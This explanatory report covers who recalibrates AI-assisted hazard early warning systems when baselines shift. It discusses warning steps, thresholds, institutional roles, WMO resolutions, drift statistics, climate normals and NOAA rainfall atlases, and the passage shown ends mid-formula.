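# Who Recalibrates AI-Assisted Early Warning Systems When Hazards Change

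## How an AI-assisted warning is produced and who does what

An early warning system includes observing a hazard, forecasting it, checking the forecast against a threshold, warning the public, and the action people take in response. Governments and aid agencies run such systems for floods, landslides, storms, earthquakes and hunger. For most of their history, these systems relied on instruments, physical models and human forecasters. In the last few years, artificial intelligence (AI) has come into use at several of these steps, mostly as machine learning software, whose developers fit its parameters to past data instead of writing out the physics.

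The people who build a warning system set its models and thresholds using past events, such as how much rain fell, which slopes gave way and how high the river rose. When an earthquake loosens the slopes or the climate warms, those settings can become inaccurate even though every component still works as designed. Someone then has to notice the problem, decide on a correction, test it and put it into service. Who does this depends on who runs each part of the warning system.

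Through the Early Warnings for All programme, the United Nations and its weather agency, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), want early warning systems to cover everyone by the end of 2027. *The role of artificial intelligence for early warning systems* (Tiggeloven, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of the world's countries still lack such a system. It reviews 324 papers on AI in this field, of which some 55% concern knowledge of risk, 38% monitoring and forecasting, 6% communication and 1% the response to a warning. About 79% of the case studies were research only, and the other 21% were prototypes or working systems.

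### One heavy-rain warning, step by step

Early on 27 August 2026, torrential rain began to fall on the Noto Peninsula, on Japan's western coast. At 6:20 a.m. the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its highest warning, Level 5, for the cities of Himi and Hakui and the towns of Shika, Hodatsushimizu and Nakanoto, according to Jiji Press' *Level 5 Heavy Rain Warnings Issued for Toyama, Ishikawa* (2026). The five municipalities also issued emergency evacuation information. The steps that lead to such warnings are much the same in most countries, although the amount of AI used at each step varies between weather services.

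A warning begins with observations. Gauges measure the rain that reaches the ground, radar locates rain in the air, and satellites track the cloud above it. AI now interprets some of this data as it arrives. At a conference for satellite users in 2026, the China Meteorological Administration launched two AI models for its Fengyun satellites. According to the agency's own figures, reported in Global Times' *China unveils AI models to assist Fengyun meteorological satellites* (2026), one model draws on more than 20 satellite products every 15 minutes and produces a written analysis of a typhoon in 27 seconds. The other uses the last two hours of satellite observations to project the movement, growth and decay of storms up to four hours ahead, a short forecast called a nowcast. Satellites matter most where radar is missing. Tiggeloven and colleagues report 37 weather radars for Africa, compared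 with 636 for Europe and the United States. WMO's *Artificial intelligence*, an overview of AI in weather services, describes a project called ANDeL that is developing satellite-based rainfall nowcasts for West Africa. The shortage of radar also leaves its developers with less data to check the nowcasts against.

Forecasts have long come from numerical weather prediction, in which a supercomputer solves physical equations for the atmosphere and approximates processes smaller than the model's grid. An AI weather model learns to compute the next state of the atmosphere from the present one without solving those equations. Its developers typically train it on decades of reanalysis, a consistent reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. *Early warning of complex climate risk with integrated artificial intelligence* (Reichstein, Benson and colleagues, 2025) attributes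 these models' better scores in global forecasts to this training data. Observations have already corrected the physical model's errors in a reanalysis, and the AI model carries those corrections into its forecasts.

AI is more established in daily service at this step than at any other. In slides for a management workshop, WMO lists the AI system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the German weather service's model, AICON, as operational. ECMWF also runs its system as an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together show the range of possible outcomes. According to Outlook Business' *How AI Could Make India's Monsoon Forecasts Faster and More Accurate*, the India Meteorological Department launched a model in May 2026 that combines AI with numerical prediction to forecast the monsoon's arrival up to four weeks ahead, and it is piloting an AI rainfall forecast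 at one-kilometre detail in a single state. Britain's weather service, the Met Office, still bases its severe weather warnings on physical models. Its *Exploring future forecasting* describes its work with Google's WeatherNext 3 as assessment in "experimental sandboxes".

Success with global forecasts does not guarantee success with a storm like the one at Noto. The rain there came from linear precipitation zones, narrow bands of storm cloud that drop heavy rain on the same strip of land for hours. WMO's governing Congress endorsed AI forecasting in October 2025, but recognised in the same resolution that considerable challenges remained for local high-impact weather and hydrology (WMO, *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings*, 2025). Many nowcasting tools, which cover this kind of rain, are still in testing or pilot use.

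Rain does more damage on soaked ground than on dry, so weather services convert rainfall into an index of danger. The Japan Meteorological Agency, for example, computes a soil water index, which estimates how much water the ground holds after recent rain. For rivers, the equivalent is a calculated flow or water level, and AI is being tested for this in several places. WMO and Google have run a pilot study of AI flood forecasting with the national services of the Czech Republic, Nigeria, Uruguay and Viet Nam. China's weather agency has built a separate run-off model for Nigeria that covers nearly 20,000 river channels in five seconds, according to City News Service's *China Unveils AI System to Sharpen Global Weather Warnings* (2026), a promotional account, but this speed is not evidence of accuracy.

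The service issues a warning when the index reaches a chosen threshold. Japan revised this part of its system on 28 May 2026, with five levels for river floods, heavy rain, landslides and storm surges. A new "danger warning" at Level 4 prompts municipalities to instruct residents to evacuate, whereas an emergency warning at Level 5 means that a disaster may already have happened (Jiji Press, *Japan to Switch to Revamped Weather Warning System*, 2026). The Level 4 threshold matters most for saving lives, because people who first hear of the danger at Level 5 may have no safe way out.

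AI methods can generate candidate thresholds. A decision tree, one of the simpler forms of machine learning, finds the value of rainfall or soil moisture that best separates past days with landslides from days without, and that value is a candidate threshold. Tiggeloven and colleagues found tree-based methods in 32% of the studies they reviewed. There is less sign of AI-generated thresholds in official practice. WMO's overview covers forecasting, impact assessment, decision support and communication, but does not mention thresholds.

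The risk map combines the hazard forecast with maps of who and what is in the hazard's path and how easily they could be harmed. This step was the weak link in Germany's Ahr valley in July 2021, when the weather forecast and warning were timely and correct but nobody anticipated the impact of the flood. A few weeks earlier, similar rain in the north-east of the country had done almost no damage, because the land there is less hilly and its sandy soil absorbs water faster. Reichstein and colleagues, who make this comparison, see a large role for AI in estimating impacts, but say the maps of exposure and vulnerability are often coarse. They also cite early studies in which impact-based warnings made little difference to outcomes, because people learned what might happen but not what to do about it. WMO still writes of AI's "potential" at this step.

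The warning must then reach the public. On 3 June 2026 Minato Ward (2026), a district of central Tokyo, passed on a text from the national agency about heavy rain. It mentioned flooding in low-lying areas and basements and advised residents to move to a safe place or prepare for evacuation if necessary. In the ward's machine-translated English version, the information goes to "the Port Authority", apparently because *minato* means harbour. The error is harmless, but it occurred in a safety message. Regional departments in China also use a language model called Fenghe for everyday weather enquiries, and it can recommend clothing for the day's weather, according to People's Daily Online's *China releases first generative AI language model for meteorological services*. Andrew Tupper, WMO's chief of early warning services, expects AI to tailor warnings to individuals. In Fiji Sun's *‘Don’t switch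 your brain off’* (2026), he gives the example of a system advising a parent to collect the children early because of a thunderstorm.

Local officials still issue the evacuation order, which is the last step. In Japan, the agency's warning prompts the municipality's instruction but does not replace it. A town has to consider factors that no rainfall index includes, such as whether the road to the shelter is open.

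### What people adjust when a hazard changes

In an invented town below a steep slope, landslides over thirty years followed about half of the days on which the soil water index passed 120, and almost none of the others. This record is the hazard baseline, meaning the past frequency, severity and local susceptibility that someone used to fit the model or threshold. The weather service sets its threshold, the value at which it issues a warning, at 120. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities or thresholds and what then happens. If the service announces a 50% chance of a landslide on 40 separate days, and the slope fails on about 20 of them, its forecasts are well calibrated.

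Suppose an earthquake then cracks the slope, which begins to fail at an index of 90. A lasting change like this is called a baseline shift, and the old threshold of 120 now misses every landslide that occurs at an index between 90 and 120. Lowering the threshold to 90 is recalibration, which means adjusting a threshold, a parameter or a probability without building a new model. In retraining, developers fit the model's internal parameters again on new or additional data. For example, they might add landslides from two rainy seasons since the earthquake to a neural network's training data.

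Changing a threshold and retraining a model require different people and different amounts of time. A forecaster can explain a new threshold in a sentence and reverse it the same day. Retraining must wait for new data and may alter the model's output for towns where nothing has changed, so someone must retest the model everywhere. AI makes it more urgent to do one or the other because, according to WMO, AI models may perform worse in rare events and in conditions that differ from their training data.

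### Control, duty and the five roles

People can keep more or less control over an automated system. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an output before it takes effect, as when a duty forecaster signs off a flood warning. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as with a public rain map that refreshes every few minutes but that a forecaster can withdraw. Under full automation, the output takes effect and nobody can stop it. Earthquake warnings leave little alternative to full automation because there are often only seconds between detection and impact.

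These labels describe a person's formal position but are a poor guide to how much attention that person pays. The new Chinese equipment for Djibouti, due in service by the end of 2026, offers one-click alerting. Whoever clicks is in the loop, whether they studied the forecast for an hour or glanced at it. Tupper had this risk in mind when he told Fiji Sun that forecasters have a responsibility "to keep our brains switched on". The labels also apply separately to issuing a warning and to changing the system behind it, so a forecaster may approve every warning but have no say over updates to the model.

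Responsibility here means the duty to do a task, and accountability means having to answer for the result. A contractor may be responsible for retraining a flood model each spring, while the director of the weather service is accountable to parliament when the model misses a flood. This arrangement works only if the director can find out what the contractor changed.

The work of keeping a warning system in step with its hazard falls to five roles:

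- The data steward keeps, corrects and documents the data that developers fit a model to and test it on.
- The model owner has the power to change the model or its parameters.
- The verifier scores forecasts against what observers recorded or against a reference dataset. AI complicates this job: because the models rest on training data and not on physical equations, WMO's *Forecasting the Future* lists robustness, fairness across regions and physical consistency among the things that are newly hard to evaluate.
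- The issuing authority is the body entitled by law or mandate to release the warning. For weather and water this is usually the national meteorological and hydrological service, the public body that issues a country's official warnings.
- The official who acts on the warning decides what to do about it, like the municipal leaders on the Noto Peninsula.

One body can hold several of these roles. A traditional weather service that runs its own gauges and model and scores its own forecasts holds the first four, so a forecaster who suspects a bad threshold can raise it with a colleague. AI tends to spread these roles across organizations, because a service can now run a model that others built, using data that others keep.

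### The World Meteorological Organization's position

In October 2025, the World Meteorological Congress, the assembly of WMO's member states and territories, adopted three resolutions that bear on AI and warnings (Resolutions 1, 3 and 4 in WMO's *Cg-Ext(2025) resolutions*, 2025). In Resolution 4, Congress called on governments, companies and universities to work together on AI for environmental prediction. According to WMO's summary of the resolution (2025), Congress also said that AI must complement existing forecasting methods and not replace them, and stressed the "single official and authoritative voice" of the national services.

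Resolution 1 does the most to assign duties. WMO's Secretary-General told members in July 2026 that Congress had used it to add a section on early warning services to WMO's Technical Regulations, the common rulebook of the national services (Saulo (2026), in *Endorsement of Early Warning Services Technical Regulations by the World Meteorological Congress*). WMO (2026) explained in a letter the following month that members "shall" operate early warning services and designate official providers "with clearly defined responsibilities". A public register lets anyone verify that an alert comes from a trusted institution. Each country must therefore name its issuing authority, even if apps and social media carry rival advice.

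Work on the forecasting technology is at an earlier stage. Resolution 3 orders a new strategy, including AI, for the worldwide network of centres that supply members with forecast products. The draft (WMO, 2025) assigned the strategy to WMO's infrastructure commission and referred to technical guidelines on AI-based prediction that were still "to be developed". In May 2026, WMO (2026) invited members to a consultation on AI and named trust, authority and data stewardship among the governance questions AI raises. The Executive Council met that June, and the Secretary-General's summary, *Outcomes of the eightieth session of the WMO Executive Council (EC-80)* (Saulo, 2026), lists no decision on AI. The next Congress opens on 14 June 2027.

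In its 2026 overview, WMO states, "Human experts remain responsible for evaluating AI outputs". It also expects these experts to interpret uncertainty, consider local vulnerabilities and turn technical information into action. This principle covers the use of forecasts but does not settle who recalibrates the system. An expert can find an output wrong and set it aside, yet have no power to change the model or the threshold that produced it.

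WMO's pilot in Malawi uses Bris, an AI model developed by the Norwegian Meteorological Institute. ECMWF supplies the software that lets a national service run forecasts locally. Malawian forecasters produce the forecasts, compare them with their existing ones and judge whether they are useful for early warnings. If Malawi's rains change, those forecasters will probably be the first to notice the model's errors, but the people who know how to retrain it work in Norway.

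## How a shifted baseline makes a sound model give wrong warnings

A warning model links a measurement, such as rainfall, to a harm, such as a landslide. Its warnings stay accurate as long as new measurements resemble the old ones and the same measurement still leads to the same harm. A baseline shift can break either condition, and the repair depends on which one has failed.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of the model's input measurements, P(X), changes, but the chance of harm at a given input, P(Y|X), stays the same. In a concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes. According to *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026), a concept shift typically requires developers to retrain or reset the model, whereas a covariate shift does not always require this.

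### Four kinds of shift

The hazard may become more frequent, which changes the model's inputs. *20th century trends of extreme precipitation conditions in the Swiss Alps* (Schmidli and Frei, 2003) reports a significant increase in heavy rain in winter and autumn at many Swiss gauges. If the slopes and riverbanks are as strong as before, a given amount of rain is as dangerous as before, so a threshold based on that danger can stay the same. But return periods and insurance prices go out of date because they depend on how often the event occurs. The model may also have to handle inputs that its training data barely cover, which is a particular concern for AI forecasts of record-breaking weather.

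A fire or an earthquake can make the ground fail under less load. *Wildfires Leave Lasting Risks* (Molinek, 2026) describes a case in Colorado's Glenwood Canyon, where the Grizzly Creek Fire burned over 30,000 acres in August 2020. Rainstorms the next summer sent debris flows, which are fast torrents of mud, rock and water, across the canyon's highway, Interstate 70, and closed it for weeks. In 2022 officials shut the highway several more times as a precaution, but no debris flows came because plants had grown back and stabilised the slopes.

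The US Geological Survey (USGS) uses a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to estimate the probability of a debris flow after a fire from terrain, burn severity and soil, as Graber, Selander and colleagues explain in *Improving estimates of postfire debris-flow hazard across the western United States*. The National Weather Service uses the results to set rainfall thresholds. USGS mapped each burned area just after the fire and did not update the map as vegetation returned, according to Eos' *A new approach can better predict debris flow hazards years after fires* (2026).

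In Glenwood Canyon the relation between rain and harm therefore changed twice, once when the fire stripped the slopes and again as they recovered. The second change can be large. *Hydrogeomorphic recovery and temporal changes* modelled the rain needed to start a debris flow in three burned areas in the southwestern United States. Just after the fires, a storm smaller than the usual yearly one was enough. After three years, it took a storm that occurs once every 10 to 25 years.

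Graber, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing changes in postfire debris-flow hazard as burned areas recover*, recalibrated the existing USGS model with new satellite data on vegetation, so that its rainfall thresholds rise as the slope recovers. In a comparison with records from 12 burned areas, the method reduced unnecessary warnings without missing more debris flows. Newly weakened ground, by contrast, needs lower thresholds, which is why Japanese authorities reduced them after the 2024 Noto earthquake.

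The people, buildings and crops in the hazard's path can also change. The Bangladesh Red Crescent follows a plan, published by the international Red Cross federation (IFRC), for acting before floods on the Jamuna, the local name for the Brahmaputra. It starts helping households when the national flood centre forecasts a water level 0.85 metres above the danger level for three days. The plan equates that level with the loss of over 25% of household assets, or with harm to over 40% of the population, in the exposed districts. If families settle on lower ground, the same water level will harm more of them, even if the river forecast remains just as accurate. The remedy is a new survey of where people live rather than a better river model. A similar mismatch arose in Malawi, where a drought insurance model assumed a slower-growing maize than many farmers had planted.

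Finally, the instruments or an upstream model can change while the hazard stays the same. The Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), which the European Commission and ECMWF developed, forecasts river flow worldwide. On 26 May 2021 its operators replaced version 2.1 with version 3.1, which has a different hydrological model. *A decision-led evaluation approach for flood forecasting system developments* (Hossain, Cloke and colleagues, 2023) tested both versions on the floods of 1999 to 2018 in Bangladesh. At short lead times, version 2.1 overestimated the flow of the Ganges by 27% on average and version 3.1 by 74%.

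GloFAS allows for errors in its simulated river flows by comparing each forecast with the model's own past simulations. On the Brahmaputra, the real flow that occurs once in five years is 75,000 cubic metres per second, but the GloFAS threshold for it is 93,000. The comparison works only if the threshold comes from the same model version as the forecast. An agency that applied a threshold from version 2.1 to a forecast from version 3.1 would be comparing flows on two different scales.

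Even a matching threshold may need adjustment, because a model's errors vary with lead time (the time between the forecast and the event). For forecasts up to 10 days ahead on the Ganges, using a single threshold for all lead times gave a false alarm ratio (the share of forecast floods that did not occur) of 0.30 in version 2.1 and 0.50 in version 3.1. When Hossain and colleagues set a separate threshold for each lead time, the ratio for version 3.1 fell to 0.29, but the share of real floods that it forecast also fell, from 96% to 70%. For version 4, ECMWF computed new return-period thresholds from the years 1980 to 2022 and told users that the upgrade had "large impacts" on results.

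This kind of shift affects AI weather models as soon as they enter service. Developers train them mostly on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, but a live forecast has to start from the operational analysis, the weather centre's estimate of the atmosphere at that moment. According to *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), about an AI model for forecasts several weeks ahead, ERA5 comes from an older version of ECMWF's physical model with a grid of about 31 kilometres, whereas the current analysis comes from a newer version at about 9 kilometres. Small initial mismatches can grow as an AI model feeds its own output back in at every step, according to *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026). Developers trained AIFS-SUBS further on operational analyses. This ties its skill to that source, so a later change to the analysis could bring the problem back.

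Replacing a sensor usually counts as an input change, because the process that causes the harm is the same. But to anyone using a fixed threshold, it looks like a changed relation. If a new rain gauge reads 10% too high, it shows 100 millimetres when only about 91 have fallen. Converting the readings back to the old scale fixes this without retraining the model.

One overall measure of drift cannot separate these cases. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) points out that changes with different causes can look the same in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, which most definitions of drift refer to. A run of false landslide warnings could mean that the slope has recovered or that the new gauge reads high. Raising the threshold would stop the false warnings either way, but if the gauge is at fault, the raised threshold will be dangerous once a technician fixes the gauge.

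### What a more frequent hazard does to a threshold

Hydrologists often describe a river's highest level in each year with a Gumbel distribution, as *Informed attribution of flood changes to decadal variation* (2020) does for peak flows in Upper Austria. The distribution has a location parameter, μ, which is the most common yearly maximum, and a scale parameter, σ, which describes how widely the maxima vary. The probability that the river exceeds a level x in a given year is

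P = 1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ))

and the level that it exceeds on average once in T years is

x = μ − σ ln(−ln(1 − 1/T)).

*Changes over time in the 100-year return value of climate model variables* (2025) gives a version of the second formula in which μ and σ can differ from year to year.

Suppose a river has a location parameter μ of 5.0 metres and a scale parameter σ of 0.4 metres. Its 20-year level, which has a yearly exceedance probability of 0.05, is 5.0 + 2.97 × 0.4, or 6.19 metres. If μ rises by half of σ, or 20 centimetres, the yearly probability of exceeding 6.19 metres becomes 0.081, and the 20-year level becomes a 12-year level. This modest rise in the ordinary yearly flood makes exceedances of the threshold 62% more frequent. A rise of about 0.7 times σ would turn a 100-year flood into a 50-year flood, a possibility that the European Environment Agency's *Floods* raises as a signal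 that protection may no longer be adequate.

The 12-year figure applies to a single step after which conditions stay constant. If the location keeps rising, the probability changes every year and the average wait is shorter. In that case, *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion* (2025) defines the return period as the expected wait, calculated from the whole sequence of yearly probabilities.

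Whether the threshold should move depends on why someone chose it. If the river tops its banks at 6.19 metres, the service should keep the threshold and expect to warn more often, and the extra warnings will be correct. But a relief fund that pays out on a 20-year flood will now pay 62% more often than it budgeted for. It can restore the old frequency by raising the threshold to 6.39 metres, but it will then pay nothing for a 6.3-metre flood, even though such a flood does as much damage as before.

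### What it does to a probability

A more frequent event can also make stated probabilities too low. Suppose landslides used to occur on 2% of days in the rainy season and now occur on 6%. These are the base rates, π₀ and π₁. A model that someone calibrated to the old base rate gives a 10% chance for tomorrow. The correction is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

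new odds = old odds × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] ÷ [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

A 10% chance is odds of 0.111. The base-rate odds have risen from 0.0204 to 0.0638, by a factor of 3.13, so the new odds are 0.348. That is a probability of about 26%. Written directly in probabilities, with p₀ for the old forecast and p₁ for the corrected one, the formula is

p₁ = p₀(π₁/π₀) ÷ [p₀(π₁/π₀) + (1 − p₀)(1 − π₁)/(1 − π₀)].

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) derives the general version, which also covers more than two outcomes, such as several levels of flood.

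The correction is valid only if P(X|Y) is unchanged, meaning that the same signs appear as often as they used to, both on days with landslides and on days without. This is plausible when the signs are symptoms of the event. For example, if a sensor detects slow creep in a slope, and slopes now fail more often, the same reading deserves more alarm.

It is less plausible when the evidence is a cause of the hazard. If landslides have tripled only because heavy rain has become more common, and a given amount of rain is as likely as before to cause one, then a 10% forecast based on rainfall is still right, and raising it to 26% would overstate the danger. The same rise in landslides can require a large correction or none, so whoever makes the correction needs to know why landslides have increased.

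### Why records reveal a shift late

The invented river also shows how slowly evidence builds up. Over 30 years, the service would expect 1.5 exceedances of its threshold at the old frequency and 2.4 at the new one, a difference that chance can easily hide. Suppose the service treats four or more exceedances in 30 years as a sign of change. If the years are independent, it will see that sign about 6% of the time when nothing has changed, and only about 22% of the time when the shift is real and all 30 years fall under the new conditions.

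Frei (2003), in *Statistical limitations for diagnosing changes in extremes from climate model simulations*, found the same limits in simulated climates: a change is less likely to be detected when events are rare and runs are short. The Swiss trend could be detected because it concerned rain that falls about once in 30 days, which gives each gauge about 365 events in 30 years. Such rain seldom causes a disaster, so the clearest trends are in the events that matter less for warnings.

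Pooling data from ten similar sites raises the expected number of floods over 30 years to 15 without the shift and 24 with it. If the service treats 22 or more as a sign of change, it will detect the real shift about seven times in ten. When nothing has changed, it will wrongly conclude that the hazard has shifted about one time in twenty. These figures assume that the sites have all changed in the same way and that their floods are independent. Neighbouring gauges often record the same storm, so ten of them provide less information than ten independent ones. Pooling can also hide a local shift, for example if one cracked slope is averaged with nine intact ones.

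*Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts* (Primo, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) describes a pre-operational method for correcting wind gust forecasts at Germany's weather service. The method fits gusts up to 27 knots separately for each station. Above 33 knots there are too few events to do this, so the developers group stations with similar climates into nine clusters. They also mark changes in the underlying weather model with an additional variable and give double weight to data from its newest version. This helps when the date of a change is known, but a slope can weaken without anyone knowing when.

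A reliability diagram plots forecast probabilities against how often the event then occurred. For a well-calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. In a simulation, *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows the curve leaving the diagonal after the base rate changes and returning after a correction. The diagram needs enough forecasts at each probability and a reliable record of outcomes. If the true chance is 26%, about ten events will follow forty forecasts of 10%, instead of the expected four. That gap is visible on the diagram, but a service that issues such a forecast three times a year needs about 13 years to collect forty.

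Drift alarms are programs that compare recent data with older data and alert someone when the two differ. *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection* (2025) describes one that examines only the inputs. It can react quickly because it does not wait for disasters, but it cannot detect a harmful change that does not appear in the inputs, such as a burned slope when the inputs are rainfall data.

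The choice of statistic also affects which changes an alarm detects. *Concept drift of simple forecast models as a diagnostic* (2025) compared changes in air pressure across the northern hemisphere and found that the places where simple prediction rules had deteriorated most were rarely those where pressure had become more variable. An alarm set to detect variability would have missed most of them. Short records require further assumptions. *Bayesian Characterization of Uncertainties Surrounding Fluvial Flood Hazard Estimates* (2020) tests river levels for sudden changes but allows for only one major change, because splitting the record further would leave too little data in each part.

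### Adjusting early or waiting for data

Physical reasoning can justify a correction long before the statistics do. A geologist who sees new cracks above a town has grounds to expect landslides after less rain, even if none has happened yet. STARDEX, a European research project on extreme weather, concluded that statistical study of records was not enough on its own and that scientists needed a better physical understanding of extremes. But the geologist can be wrong, and an early correction then produces false alarms. Waiting for data avoids those false alarms but risks missing real landslides.

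The usual statistical test favours waiting because its starting assumption is that nothing has changed. *A risk-based approach to flood management decisions in a nonstationary world* (Rosner, Vogel and Kirshen, 2014) objects that this gives little attention to the chance of ignoring a real trend. It proposes comparing choices by expected regret, the extra cost of a choice compared with the best one in hindsight, weighted by how likely each situation is. The paper concerns flood defences, where the damage from doing too little often far exceeds the cost of doing too much, as Schultz (2014) explains in a summary for Eos.

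The same method applies to a warning threshold. Suppose geologists put the chance that the slope has weakened at 30%. If it has weakened, keeping the old threshold leads to a missed landslide, with a loss of 50 units. If it has not, lowering the threshold leads to five needless evacuations, with a loss of 1 unit each. The expected regret is 0.3 × 50 = 15 for keeping the old threshold and 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 for lowering it. Lowering the threshold is better whenever the chance of a weakened slope exceeds about 9%.

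The answer depends heavily on how much a false alarm costs. If each evacuation costs 10 units, the service should lower the threshold only when the chance exceeds 50%. Molinek cites an estimate that the 2021 closure of Glenwood Canyon cost the national economy about $1 million an hour. Needless warnings may also lead people to ignore later ones, an effect that is much harder to include in the calculation.

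People who use the same forecast also disagree about which errors they can accept. In interviews in Bangladesh, Hossain and colleagues found that users would accept false alarms in up to 30% of evacuation warnings and wanted at least 60% of floods detected. For distributing aid 15 days ahead, humanitarian agencies would accept a 50% false alarm rate and a 50% detection rate, because aid remains useful if the flood comes late. No single threshold is best for both groups, and more data would not settle which of them should have priority.

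Someone therefore needs the authority to weigh these consequences and to change the threshold again as evidence arrives. After the Colorado fire, USGS mapped the hazard, the National Weather Service set the rainfall thresholds, and officials closed the road. Emergency managers in Washington state regularly ask Nancy Calhoun, who manages the state's programme on debris flows after fires, whether an old burn scar is still dangerous. She told Eos that she had no data on which to base an updated answer. USGS planned to begin using the new method in the 2026 fire season, but only for some of the higher-profile fires.

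## Who keeps the data and chooses the reference period

A data steward determines much of how a warning model behaves before its developers begin work. The steward decides which years count as normal, which past disasters enter the inventory, how to fill gaps and adjust for changes in instruments, and when to close the record so that others can fit a model to it. Developers usually treat the resulting record as fact. If the steward leaves a landslide out of the inventory, a machine-learning model is trained to treat the slope as safe that day.

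Errors in records of extreme events do the most harm. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) found one while revising its rainfall statistics for the east coast. On 16 September 1999, during Hurricane Floyd, an observer in Murfreesboro, North Carolina, wrote down 11.10 inches of rain, but the archive held 1.10. NOAA's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026) lists other ways an extreme can go missing: the gauge malfunctions, a flood damages the equipment, or nobody digitises the paper form. Some of these failures are more likely in a violent storm than on an ordinary day, so the surviving record tends to make the hazard look milder than it is. NOAA staff now search old reports for missing storms and restore those that are well documented or that nearby stations recorded.

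Such checking takes too long for warnings. Cincinnati's sewer district has over 30 rain gauges in its county and recalibrates them every year. It gets the readings at once, but a full manual check takes about a month, or a few days after an extreme storm, according to WVXU's *What is a 1,000-year storm and why does it matter?* (2026). Developers can wait for the checked data, but forecasters have to use the raw readings. A model trained only on checked data will therefore be run on data containing errors that were absent from its training data.

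### Climate normals and anomalies

The most widely shared reference period is the 30 years over which climate normals are averaged. National services calculate normals for their own stations under WMO's rules, and NOAA's data centre collects and publishes them for the whole world, according to WMO's *CLINO WebApp*. The choice of 30 years was largely accidental, since only 30 years of data were available when the recommendation was first made (WMO's guidelines on normals, 2017).

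The standard periods previously did not overlap, so 1961–1990 would have stayed in force until 1991–2020 was complete. In 2015 the World Meteorological Congress decided to update the normals every ten years. WMO (2021) told members that the old practice was unlikely to give good guidance for most uses in a changing climate. If a station warms steadily by 0.3°C per decade, then by 2020 its 1961–1990 normal is about 1.3°C cooler than the current climate, and its 1981–2010 normal is about 0.7°C cooler. Updating every ten years nearly halves the worst error, but it takes a lot of work. The move to 1991–2020 took two years and involved more than 140 countries, according to Meteorological Technology International's *WMO releases global update of climate data sets*.

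An anomaly is the difference between an observation and the average for the reference period. If a month averages 21.5°C, its anomaly is +1.5°C against an old normal of 20°C, but only +0.5°C against a new normal of 21°C. NOAA uses more than one reference period. It reported that the US summer of 2026 was 3.5°F warmer than the 20th-century average, according to CBS News' *The U.S. just had its hottest summer on record, NOAA says* (2026). Its November outlook uses 1991–2020, as El Cronista's *Thanksgiving 2026 weather forecast* (2026) notes. A recent period reflects what people are used to. A fixed early period shows long-term warming, which is why WMO has kept 1961–1990 for assessing long-term climate change.

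The choice of reference period directly affects any threshold defined as a departure from normal. Suppose a drought fund pays out when seasonal rain is more than 15% below normal, and an update lowers the normal from 800 to 700 millimetres because the region has become drier. A season with 650 millimetres is 19% below the old normal but only 7% below the new one. The fund would have paid out before the update but not after it, although the crops received the same rain. Whoever updated the normal has recalibrated the fund's threshold, perhaps without knowing that the fund exists.

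WMO also sets rules for incomplete records. A service should calculate a normal for a given month only if it has valid data for that month in at least 24 of the 30 years. It should not calculate a monthly mean temperature if 11 or more days are missing, or if five or more consecutive days are missing. Gaps in rainfall totals are harder to handle because a single missing day could contain the month's biggest storm, so the service must estimate the missing amount or leave the month out. Estimates can also introduce bias. If staff use radar to identify which missing days were dry, and fill in only those, the wet days stay missing and the record becomes too dry.

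Changing an instrument or moving a station can make older readings inconsistent with newer ones. WMO values consistency over perfect siting. A thermometer at a clifftop lighthouse, for example, may break the siting standards and still give a useful record if it has stood there for 100 years. Where a station has changed, the steward can exclude it or adjust the older readings to match the newer ones, though WMO acknowledges that some countries lack the resources to do either. Adjustment can also hide a baseline shift, because a steward without notes on the station's history may mistake a real change for the effect of a new sensor and remove it.

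### The US rainfall atlases

Averages do not show how rare a cloudburst is, so the United States relies on NOAA's precipitation frequency atlas. The atlas lists the depth of rain that has a given chance of being exceeded in any year, for durations from five minutes to 60 days. In Cincinnati, a 1,000-year storm, which has a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year, brings 4.83 inches of rain in three hours or 7.46 inches in 24 hours. Engineers use these figures to design drains, roofs and roads, and officials use them to describe how unusual a storm was.

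The current edition, Atlas 14, assumes a stationary climate, in which extreme rain does not change significantly over time. Storms from 1950 and 2010 can then be used to estimate the same odds, which helps because extremes are scarce. But if storms have become heavier, the older records make the estimates too low. The age of Atlas 14 also varies because NOAA published it region by region. The volume for Ohio and Indiana dates from 2004, the one for Texas from 2018 and the one for Montana from 2024. Indiana's state climatologist, Beth Hall, says that a 100-year event of 20 years ago might now be a 50-year event (Sommer, 2026, *Midwest is overwhelmed by rainfall caused by rising temps*).

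Until 2018, most places in Texas used a rainfall atlas from 1961. The volume that replaced it raised the benchmark rainfalls west of San Antonio by 30 to 40%, according to KEDT's *Latest Precipitation Models Still Seem to Underestimate Risk* (2026). Even so, four days of rain at Uvalde and Sabinal in July 2026 ranked as a 1,000-year event, a year after another such event on the Guadalupe River. Matthew Berg, a scientist at a Houston risk management firm, told KEDT that the estimates appear too low.

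Two storms are weak evidence for this, because a 1,000-year total can occur in many places in a large state and over many of the durations the atlas covers. If there were 500 independent combinations of place and duration, Texas would get one such total every two years on average. Berg also cites historical accounts of floods, which suggest that the risk was always higher than estimated, and the warming climate. A longer record can correct estimates that were always too low while keeping the old assumption, but accounting for warming requires a different method.

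Atlas 15 is NOAA's attempt at that method. Volume 1 will estimate today's odds from past observations while allowing for trends in them, and Volume 2 will project the odds up to the year 2100. NOAA released a pilot for Montana in September 2024. Smith (2025), in *NOAA Atlas 15 Overview*, describes its steps. The team combined each station's yearly maxima with those of nearby stations, weighted by factors such as distance and elevation, and fitted an extreme-value distribution, a more general form of the Gumbel. The team's data also included global temperature. In a simple version of such a model, the location parameter is

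μ = a + bG

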